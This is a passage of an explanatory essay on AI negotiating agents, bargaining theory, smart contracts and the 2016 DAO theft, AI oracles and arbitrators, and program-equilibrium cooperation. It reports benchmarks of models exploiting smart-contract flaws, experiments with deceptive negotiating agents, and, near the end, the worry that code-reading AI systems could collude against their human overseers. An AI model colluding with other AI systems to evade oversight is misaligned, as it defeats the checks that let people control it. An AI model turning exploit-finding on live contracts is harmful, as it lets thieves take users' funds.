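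More capable models do not always bargain better, however. Liang and Xu found that the most capable model from Alibaba's Qwen family did worst as a seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the gain. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results. Special training can matter more. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically to bargain won 41% of the gain as a buyer against GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 itself won only 18% in the same position. A state or company without the best general model might therefore still be able to train a good negotiator.

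### Advisers to human negotiators

An adviser avoids some of these risks because a person approves every offer, but this also loses most of the speed, and a persuasive adviser could still lead its user into a bad deal. Shahidi and colleagues treat advice as one of the two main ways AI could lower the costs of using markets, and cite research finding that algorithmic help with job-application essays significantly raised hiring rates. This suggests that AI can help people present themselves, but bargaining also requires them to decide what to reveal and when to walk away.

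Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a human mediator could have the Habermas Machine write a first draft, then edit it before showing it to the parties. This seems a more realistic first step in diplomacy than handing the whole task to a machine.

### A limit that better bargaining cannot remove

Even ideal negotiators would sometimes fail to make a worthwhile deal. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) calls their theorem one of the most famous impossibility results in economics. It says that no method of bargaining can meet all of these conditions:

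- The parties trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Neither side can gain by misrepresenting its value.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to subsidise the deal.

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade creates a gain of v − c. If the two traded whenever v was greater than c, the average gain would be 1/6, counting failed negotiations as zero.

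The difficulty is making honesty at least as profitable as lying. A buyer can understate v to get a lower price, at the risk of losing the deal. To remove the incentive to lie, the buyer's expected profit must rise with v at a rate equal to the chance of a trade. If they trade whenever v is above c, that chance is v, so the buyer's expected profit must be at least v²/2. This averages 1/6 across all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected profit must also average at least 1/6. Honesty therefore requires an average combined profit of at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6.

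The best the parties can do is give up the least valuable trades. If they trade only when v exceeds c by at least t, the average gain and the profits needed for honesty are

gain = (1 − t)²(1 + 2t)/6

profits needed = (1 − t)³/3

The gain is large enough to cover the profits once t reaches 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other method does better in this case. The lost 16% comes from the many small deals that fail, which make up about 44% of all worthwhile trades.

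A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides write down a price in secret and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If each expects the other to shade its price, the best offer for a buyer with value v is 2v/3 + 1/12, and the best asking price for a seller with cost c is 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 then offers about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they do not trade, even though a deal would have been worth 0.2.

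The theorem applies only if the parties are unsure whether any worthwhile deal exists. When they know one exists, a fixed price can be enough. In the earlier dispute, for example, a split of 70 for A and 30 for B avoids war whether A is weak or strong. B risks war only because it hopes to keep more than 30.

### Why evidence helps when privacy and speed do not

Secure multiparty computation or a trusted execution environment could keep both figures secret, but the price would still depend on them, so a buyer with a value of 0.6 would still have reason to enter 0.5. The theorem covers even an honest mediator who never reveals what either side has said, so better secrecy cannot get around it.

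Speed doesn't help either, because the theorem covers every possible procedure, including one in which two agents exchange a million offers in a second. Faster agents can save the time people would have spent haggling, but each still has the same reason to hide the worst terms it would accept.

If the price depends on verified figures, neither the buyer nor the seller has to be rewarded for honesty. The buyer might prove its value, v, with a signed contract to resell the item, and the seller might prove its cost, c, by letting a confidential go-between read its audited accounts. The two can then trade whenever v is above c and split the gain equally.

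Evidence from one side is enough to save every worthwhile trade, but the other side then takes all the profit. If the seller proves its cost and the buyer proves nothing, the buyer still needs an average profit of 1/6 to report its value honestly, which is the entire gain from trade. Each side therefore has good reason to show its evidence only if the other does so at the same time.

This works best for values that can be documented. A manufacturer can show its costs with invoices, but how much a government would concede to avoid a war may depend on its leaders' private judgement, which no auditor can check. The parties must also trust whoever signed or audited the evidence.

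The high deal rates in the AI experiments are consistent with the theorem. In Liang and Xu's experiment, only the buyer had private information. In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, the sellers' limits fell within a fairly narrow range, and some agents gave away more than a strategic negotiator would. When the same researchers trained two smaller models to imitate a stronger negotiator, the models' share of the gain roughly doubled, but they reached fewer deals. Further training restored the deal rate but reduced their share. Today's high deal rates may fall as companies train their agents to bargain harder.

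### Will agents make bargaining nearly free?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap enough, a polluter and its neighbours could settle without a regulator. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make this practical. Krier imagines a delivery truck's agent paying a small fee to residents who want clean air, or choosing another route if the fee is too high. Agents for ten thousand residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly, and negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies.

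Shahidi and colleagues make a similar argument more cautiously. Because an agent costs little to run, it could hold many negotiations at once and start them much earlier, for example more than a year ahead for a summer rental.

The experiments support part of this. Liang and Xu's agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal negotiators. At the rate of loss the researchers assumed for delay, this destroyed 21–34% of the possible gain. If a round takes only seconds, most of that loss disappears, but impatience also helps make people settle. The patience that the researchers assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation in the agents' splits that the experiment's design could explain. Both agents knew these settings, whereas in a real negotiation every delegate would claim to be patient and face no penalty for saying so.

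Krier's answer to people who hold out for more money also has a weakness. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Krier suggests that each owner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept and software turn these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone would get the same payment, so Krier expects that asking for more would only put the deal at risk. But because everyone must agree, the payment has to be at least as high as the highest figure, so the owner who enters that figure can raise it and get more. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, which would discourage exaggeration, but somebody would need the power to collect the tax.

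Making bargaining easier also creates new problems. Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion, as when AI-written job applications flood employers and make good candidates harder to find. One remedy is to charge for each message or application, which deliberately restores some of the friction that the agents removed. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the models never returned to 10.9% of the negotiations they opened partway through the year. An AI agent loses almost nothing when this happens, but a human supplier might have spent hours preparing an offer.

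Agents that negotiate well one-to-one can also fail when they face competitors. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiator trained only in separate two-party negotiations. It made far fewer deals once other agents competed with it for scarce demand. A version trained alongside competitors avoided that problem but failed because the data it received in use differed from its training data.

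Firms may respond to capable shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare, and buyers' agents may withhold information to get better terms. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Their caution seems justified, because messages that take less effort to send make it easier to look for a deal but also easier to mislead the other side.

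Krier is optimistic about inequality, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests that governments could provide basic agents to people who can't afford them. The comparison fails if agents bargain better with more computing power. Shahidi and colleagues note that the price of an agent could then rise with the stakes, so the richer side could outspend the other in the most important negotiations. A weaker party that foresees this may refuse to delegate. The two sides could instead agree to use the same model with equal computing power and check this through attestation, although each would still write its own instructions.

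Krier relies on courts to enforce the agents' agreements, and admits that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later. Rival states usually have no such court. For small contracts, Krier suggests escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. States could try this too if they found a third party that neither controlled.

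## Smart contracts and the 2016 DAO theft

Escrow requires a third party that both sides trust to hold the money, and two hostile states may not have one. A smart contract replaces the escrow agent with a program on a blockchain, which is a record of ownership that thousands of computers keep in identical copies.

### How a smart contract enforces itself

An ordinary contract leaves the assets with the parties, so if one of them breaks it, a court has to make that party pay. A smart contract takes the assets first. Suppose A promises B that it will do something within a year and backs the promise with a deposit:

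1. The two sides agree on a program and read its code. The program has its own account on the blockchain, and no person holds a key to that account.
2. A sends the deposit to the account. From then on, it can leave only under the program's rules.
3. The program receives a message reporting whether A kept its promise. If A did, the program returns the deposit. If not, it sends the deposit to B.
4. Every computer on the network runs the same code on the same message and arrives at the same new balances. If A's computers record something different, the others reject it.

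A can't refuse to pay, because it no longer has the money, and bribing the owner of one computer in the network achieves nothing. B can see exactly what A has committed to. Programs that base their actions on each other's code take this idea further. Both sides still have to trust that the code does what they think it does and that the people who run the network will keep accepting its results, and both assumptions failed in 2016.

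### The DAO

The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund without managers. It ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain that was then less than a year old. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people sent it about 12 million of Ethereum's currency, ether, worth about $150 million and roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence. Investors would vote on which projects to fund, and anyone who disagreed could leave by moving their share into a new fund, called a child DAO, and withdrawing it about a month later.

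The flaw was in the procedure for leaving the DAO, which paid investors before updating its records. An investor's account could itself be a program, and when a payment arrived, that program could immediately call the procedure again. The DAO then checked its records, which still showed the investor's full share, and paid a second time. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy.

On 17 June 2016, an unknown attacker repeatedly exploited a flaw in The DAO's code to move 3.6 million ether into a child DAO. The ether was worth about $70 million before the news broke and about $50 million after the price fell. The waiting period for withdrawals also applied to the attacker, which gave everyone else about a month to respond.

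On 21 June, a group of volunteers began using the same flaw to take most of the remaining money before anyone else could. The amount was about 8.1 million ether, according to *Revisiting “The DAO”*, a history by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The volunteers could also have pursued the attacker into the child DAO, but BitMEX explains that each side could then have kept following the other into new child funds, tying up the money until one of them gave up. On 24 June, developers proposed that the network ignore the attacker's transactions. They dropped this plan when researchers found that it would let anyone clog the network cheaply.

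The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's software that would rewrite the record. In an online poll where each ether counted as one vote, 87% of the votes favoured the fork, but holders of only 5.5% of all ether took part, and about a quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address. On 20 July, most of the network switched to new software that moved the DAO's ether, including the stolen ether, into a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

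A minority refused to switch from the old software, and on their version of the record the attacker still owned the 3.6 million coins. That chain, Ethereum Classic, still operates today.

Ethereum's computers followed the DAO's code exactly during the theft. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it, and someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that taking the money was therefore legitimate. Most of the network's users disagreed, and enough of them changed their software at once to override the code.

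They have not done so consistently. In 2017, a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether, also worth about $150 million at the time, in wallets made by the company Parity. The owners could not win enough support for a rescue. Rivals therefore can't assume that a contract is final, or that the network will correct an obvious injustice. A state about to lose a very large deposit would have a strong reason to campaign for a fork, and could put pressure on any companies in its territory that help run the network.

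### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose that A would gain 50 units by cheating and that inspectors would catch it with probability 0.8. A keeps the 50 even if they catch it, and loses only its deposit, D. If A is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, cheating is worth

50 − 0.8D

A's expected gain from cheating falls to zero when the deposit D is 50/0.8 = 62.5, so a smaller deposit will not deter A. If the inspectors would catch A only one time in ten, the deposit would have to be 500. Better verification therefore reduces the deposit needed. With the original 80% chance of detection, a deposit of 12.5 would be enough if A also had to give up its gain when caught.

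Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest A. If they do so in 5% of periods, A loses an average of 0.05 × 62.5, or about 3 units per period, and will not join a deal worth less than that. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because A risks its deposit even if it behaves. A expects 50 − 0.8D from cheating and −0.05D from honesty, so the deposit D has to rise to 50/(0.8 − 0.05), or about 67, to deter cheating.

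The two sides must also decide who gets a forfeited deposit. If B gets it, B has a reason to fabricate evidence against A. The program could destroy the money instead, but then B gets no compensation when A cheats.

States will rarely lock up deposits as large as their gains from cheating. In the ten-year dispute described earlier, A grew stronger after the first year and could then gain 190 units by breaking its promise to B. Even if B were certain to notice, A would need a deposit of at least 190 units, more than three times what it would receive from the deal in the first year. A rising power would struggle to deposit that much because its wealth lies mostly in the future. The stakes in an arms agreement could be much higher. A government that expects to win a war by cheating, or to lose one by complying, will not be much deterred by the loss of a deposit.

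The currency is another difficulty because the price of ether can halve within months. Tokens tied to the dollar are more stable, but the companies that issue the largest ones can freeze them, and a government could order a freeze.

A smart contract also controls only what the blockchain records. It can't seize a factory or stop an army. The parties could create a token that represents ownership of the factory, but B gains little from receiving it if A's soldiers are guarding the building. Chips that enforce rules on computing might extend automatic enforcement to one kind of physical asset, but most of what states fight over has no such mechanism.

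Deposits are better suited to small promises that the network can check automatically, such as a promise not to quit a secure multiparty computation after learning the answer. Each party could lock up a deposit and agree to post its final message on the blockchain by a deadline. The program can check whether a valid message has arrived, so nobody has to judge who quit.

### The oracle problem

Most promises concern events outside the blockchain, which a smart contract can't observe. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains that every computer on the network must be able to repeat the contract's calculations and get the same result, but a website might give each computer a different answer. The contract therefore needs an oracle, a source that reports what happened. If the oracle is wrong, the contract will carry out the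 wrong outcome. Kota cites losses of over $400 million from 41 attacks on oracles in 2022. *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* (White) describes a more recent case, in which an attacker forged a price report so that a lending system valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, then borrowed against it.

Flight delays are among the easiest cases of the problem, because public data show when a plane lands and passengers can't alter the data. In 2017 the French insurer AXA launched fizzy, a policy that used a smart contract on Ethereum to check flight data and trigger a payment if a plane was more than two hours late, without the customer having to file a claim. AXA discontinued it in 2019 after demand proved too low. An ordinary database could have triggered the same payments, and customers had little reason to care about the blockchain because AXA chose the data source and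 paid the claims itself in ordinary money.

Oracles have more trouble with questions of interpretation. Polymarket, a blockchain betting site, settles many of its bets through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and backs it with a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set time, from two hours to two days, it stands. According to Kota, only about 1.5% of answers are disputed. In a dispute, holders of UMA's token vote. DL News reports that the votes stay secret until the end and that voters in the minority pay a penalty.

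*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a 2025 Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some bettors called this a suit, but others objected that the pieces did not match or that there was no tie. The token holders decided it was not a suit, and many who had bet "yes" called the decision unfair.

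The penalty encourages voters to agree with each other, even when the answer they agree on is wrong. Someone who thought the outfit was a suit but expected most others to vote "no" would do best to vote "no" too.

Voters can also bet on the questions they decide. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that $242 million of bets changed hands, while all of UMA's tokens were worth only $95 million. The ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens usually voted. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and trading volume exaggerates the money at stake because people can trade the same bet many times. Still, this kind of oracle is safe only if corrupting it costs more than a false answer would earn. UMA's design aims to meet this condition, but that becomes harder as the bets grow, and a treaty deposit worth billions could easily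 make corruption profitable.

A cheater can also tamper with the evidence instead of the oracle. On 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that of the rest of Paris. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an anonymous Polymarket user who had bet on a high of 22°C won $21,398, and that meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. French police began investigating possible tampering with the weather station, according to Michigan Public (2026), though neither outlet reported proof. Tampering would be a greater danger in an arms agreement, because the sensors would often be on the territory of the state they monitor.

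### Incomplete contracts

The bettors had all seen the photographs but had not agreed on what the word "suit" meant, so better sensors would not have settled their argument. Economists call a contract incomplete if it fails to specify what should happen in every situation that could arise. The parties may leave out a situation because they don't foresee it, find it too costly to describe, or know that no court could verify it. For example, a buyer and a supplier may both see that a part is shoddy but be unable to prove it to a judge.

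In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that such gaps make it important who holds the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Under a paper contract, the parties can renegotiate or ask a court to fill the gap. A smart contract always produces some result, even in a situation nobody anticipated. The DAO's programmers had not planned for a recipient that requested its money again halfway through a payment, and the code paid again. The residual rights of control ended up with whoever could persuade most of the network to change its software.

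Agreements between states depend heavily on terms such as "good faith" and "material breach", which no programmer can turn into exact rules. A smart contract for a treaty would have to replace these terms with narrower ones or refer questions about their meaning to a judge.

### AI as oracle and arbitrator

A language model could be that judge. It can read inspection reports and news articles, apply a clause written in ordinary language, and return an answer the program can act on. This would be much faster than human arbitration, and the parties could test the model on invented cases before signing.

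Several researchers have tested models on questions from prediction markets. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, from the oracle supplier Chainlink, describes a trial on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Kota reports that this system was right 99.7% of the time on sports but only 84–85% on politics and cryptocurrency.

Kota's own experiment used 1,189 questions that the American exchange Kalshi had already settled. Three models from different developers, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, read the same search results and answered yes or no. The best model was right 82.42% of the time. When the three voted, with more weight for confident answers, accuracy rose only to 83.43%. The models tended to get the same questions wrong. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time.

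When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any single model, because models that were confidently wrong persuaded others to abandon correct answers. This is a bad sign for disputes between rivals, where each side would make the most persuasive case it could.

The models did much better when they were allowed to skip questions. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

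In the deposit example, if an AI judge were wrong 17% of the time in each direction, A would need a deposit of 50/(0.83 − 0.17), or about 76 units, and an honest A would lose about 13 units per period to false alarms. With an error rate of 2%, the deposit would be about 52 units and the loss about 1. Newer models should make fewer mistakes than the ones Kota used, but a state with billions at stake could plant false evidence, which Kota's experiment did not test. Adding more judges would help little if they all read the same planted documents.

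Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions, all of which had already been disputed. They gave the models each question's rules and had them search for information from before the final vote. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's decision 89.58% of the time, and the weakest model, a version of GPT-4o, did so 71.43% of the time. This measures agreement with the token holders, so a model that made the same mistake as they did would be scored as correct.

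The models were poor at predicting disputes. When Wen and colleagues showed them the rules for equal numbers of disputed and undisputed questions, the best model classified 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Rivals therefore probably can't rely on an AI to find all the wording that will cause disputes, and they will still need a procedure for settling them.

a16z crypto, a venture capital investor, has proposed recording the judge's exact model and prompt on the blockchain when the parties make the contract. Neither side could then change the judge once it saw how a dispute was going. But each side could also practise on its own copy, as with a confidential go-between. A treaty might last for decades, too, and a model from its first year would become steadily easier to fool as newer systems learned to exploit its weaknesses. The parties would need a rule for replacing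 it, and whoever controlled the replacement would hold some of the residual rights of control.

### AI as auditor and thief

AI can also search contract code for flaws like the DAO's. The code of many smart contracts is public, and a thief who finds a flaw can take the money directly, so this ability helps both defenders and attackers.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published tests on copies of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. Ten models between them found working attacks on 207. The older thefts might have appeared in some models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at thefts that happened after that data ended. Three models found attacks for 55.8% of these, worth up to $4.6 million in simulated money.

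They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 for the whole search, so a thief would barely have made a profit. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

The models improved quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that, on a test of 117 serious flaws drawn mostly from open auditing competitions, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% for carrying out attacks, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. But OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that the test included at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

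AI models had more trouble finding and fixing flaws than exploiting them. OpenAI noted that models sometimes stopped searching after finding one problem. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 541 past attacks, showed a similar pattern. The best overall system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% for attacks, 37.5% for locating and classifying flaws, and 23.4% for repairs. For the attacks, however, the system was told which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had. Repairs are difficult because the contract must keep working for honest users. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs also let all the legitimate transactions through.

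In many cases nobody could have installed a repair anyway, because 388 of the 541 contracts had no built-in way to replace their code. If one rival can change the code, the contract no longer binds that rival, but if nobody can, a flaw stays until somebody exploits it. Rivals could require both sides to approve any change, but a side that stands to gain from a flaw would refuse to fix it.

It is therefore best to find flaws before anyone sends a deposit, when there is nothing to steal. At a few dollars per search, both sides could afford to run every available model on the code many times. But a state with a stronger private model might find a flaw that its rival's models had missed, sign the contract, and exploit the flaw once the deposit was made. Keeping the contract short reduces this risk. A program that holds one deposit and can pay it to only two parties is far simpler than an investment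 fund, and the two sides could ask for a computer-checked proof that its code meets a written specification. They would still have to check that the specification matched the deal they intended.

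## Programs that commit by reading each other's code

Smart contracts bind a party by holding its money. A party can also bind itself without a deposit by having a program decide for it and letting the other side's program read the code first. Game theorists have studied this idea since the 1980s, usually with the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A and B have signed an arms agreement. Each must decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep it (cooperate) or cheat (defect). The table gives A's payoff first.

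| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one unit more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

### Matching the text exactly

Now suppose that each side submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that both sides submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 2. If B switches to any other program, A's program defects, so B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

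Two programs that cooperate only if their texts are identical will both defect if one text contains an extra space. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate" would also fail the test, although it follows the same rule. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

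Two governments already drafting a treaty could agree on the exact text of their programs, but they would have to agree again after every update. A looser test can be worse. Oesterheld recalls an early programming tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. The winner apparently included those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

A better test would check what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. A program could run the other and copy its choice, but if both do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and neither ever finishes.

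Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that reasons about its opponent's code instead of running it. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

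It is harder to see what two FairBots do, since each needs a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem says that it can also prove P itself. Let P be "both programs cooperate":

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. It then contains a proof that A's program cooperates and a proof that B's does.
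2. A's program would find the proof about B's and cooperate. B's program would find the proof about A's and cooperate too.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows directly from the two programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

An unlimited proof search might never end, so a usable version checks only proofs up to a certain length and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even when their limits and programming languages differ.

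A program's behavior depends heavily on what it tries to prove. A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. By the same argument, two of these prove that they will both defect, and do so. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when the trusting program meets a FairBot with the same search limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

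These programs are mostly of theoretical interest, because they search for proofs and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with proof length. Duclaux and colleagues call this search computationally impractical, and they proved how the programs would behave instead of running them.

### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler way out of the infinite loop. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies the opponent's move.

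Suppose both sides submit this program with ε = 0.05. A's program will probably run B's, which will probably run A's, and so on, but at every level there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates without running the other. The chance that the chain is still going after 100 levels is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, and the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε = 19. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice, so both sides cooperate.

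B can't gain by cheating. If B's program cooperates with probability q, A's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and B can expect

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

This rises with q as long as ε is below one half, so B does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2, compared with 1.1 if it always defects. A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the programs run longer.

Programs using the two repairs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld describes a proof-based program that cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, so will the other". This is easy to prove when the other program is the simulating one, because the simulating program copies the other program's move.

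Simulation becomes harder with three or more parties. With three, each program has to run two others, which each run two more. At ε = 0.05, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which makes every branch stop at the same depth. The parties then have to agree on a public source of randomness. Without one, two parties might see different simulations of a third and fail to punish it together. Cooper and colleagues proved that this makes some agreements impossible.

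### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A program is only one kind of conditional commitment. In 2010 Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet studied commitment devices in general, meaning anything that determines what a party will do based on the devices the others have chosen. A company's bylaws or a country's constitution might count. Like Tennenholtz in a similar theorem, they proved that such devices can sustain almost any outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

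That includes very unequal outcomes. A could submit a program that cooperates only 60% of the time, and only if B's program always cooperates. A would get 2.4 on average and B would get 1.2. B would still accept, because it would get only 1 otherwise. Programs that read each other's code can enforce a deal, but the parties still have to bargain over its terms.

### Revealing a secret only to a safe program

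These results assume that the parties have no secrets from each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend them to private information. Their example is a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but refuses because the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other side could attack.

The same thing could happen in the dispute over 100 units, where a war was worth 70 to a strong A and 50 to a weak one. B's best choice was to offer 50 and accept a one-in-four risk of war, which gave it 40 units on average. Suppose the evidence of A's strength also shows where its most vulnerable base is. A strong A that hands over this evidence might get its 70 units and then lose the base.

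With conditional disclosure, A's program reads B's program first. It releases the evidence only if B's program will leave the base alone and offer 71 units to a strong A or 51 to a weak one. Otherwise, B learns nothing. If B's program meets the condition, the two avoid war, A gets one unit more than it would from fighting, and B can expect 0.75 × 49 + 0.25 × 29 = 44 units instead of 40.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party, whatever its secret, at least what it could expect if the others did their best to punish it. This includes outcomes that waste nothing, which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible for a buyer and a seller who can only make claims about their values. The result depends on strong assumptions:

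- A party can withhold its evidence but can't falsify it.
- Each side can read the other's device, and that device really controls what the other side does.
- The parties agree on how likely each possible secret is.
- They share a source of randomness that all of them trust.

The devices in the theorem identify each other by exact matching, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapted Oesterheld's program, which evaluates opponents by their behaviour. The adapted version occasionally discloses its secret without checking, which leaves it slightly exploitable. If u is the largest payoff in the game, nobody can gain more than u((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1) by cheating. With ε = 0.01 and u = 100, that limit is about 2 units.

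Another practical difficulty is that a program's code may itself contain the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of both AI agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer that reports only their decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything that the other side's device had refused to disclose, the computer would delete everything. This resembles a trusted execution environment and has the same weakness if one of the rivals owns the machine.

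### Experiments with language models

Until recently, people wrote all of these programs by hand. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, which would avoid formal proofs. The approach depends on how accurately the models interpret the code.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Newer models would probably do better, but none of these programs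 were designed to fool a model, as a rival's program might be.

In a second experiment, agents running on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in ten successive contests. Before each contest, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its new program could read the opponent's current one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest agents who played against them lost only moderate amounts.

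The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first contest and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents increasingly relied on variants of "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each contest had ten rounds, so a program could punish cheating without reading any code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about one-off deals, where reading the code is the only protection.

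Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the honest type or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players on a grid could take coins that were worth more to their opponent, the purely self-interested type always took over.

Duclaux and colleagues ran a similar simulation with eight handwritten programs, including FairBot, in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs of how the programs play against each other.

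The researchers then limited how much each program could learn about its opponent. With narrow exceptions, more transparency led to more cooperation. They also proved that transparency is useless if both sides can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. The possible stable outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both sides defect.

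Duclaux and colleagues worry about this kind of cooperation. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other, and systems that can read each other's code may find it easier to collude against the people overseeing them.

### Who could use this?

A neural network is a program, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that no one can read like ordinary code. A chip can attest which weights it is running. If A and B use the same model, they could therefore apply Tennenholtz's rule by comparing hashes of the weights, without understanding the model. They would also have to compare prompts, because the same model can cooperate under one prompt and defect under another. This method works well for copies of a single AI system but less well for rivals that each have their own.

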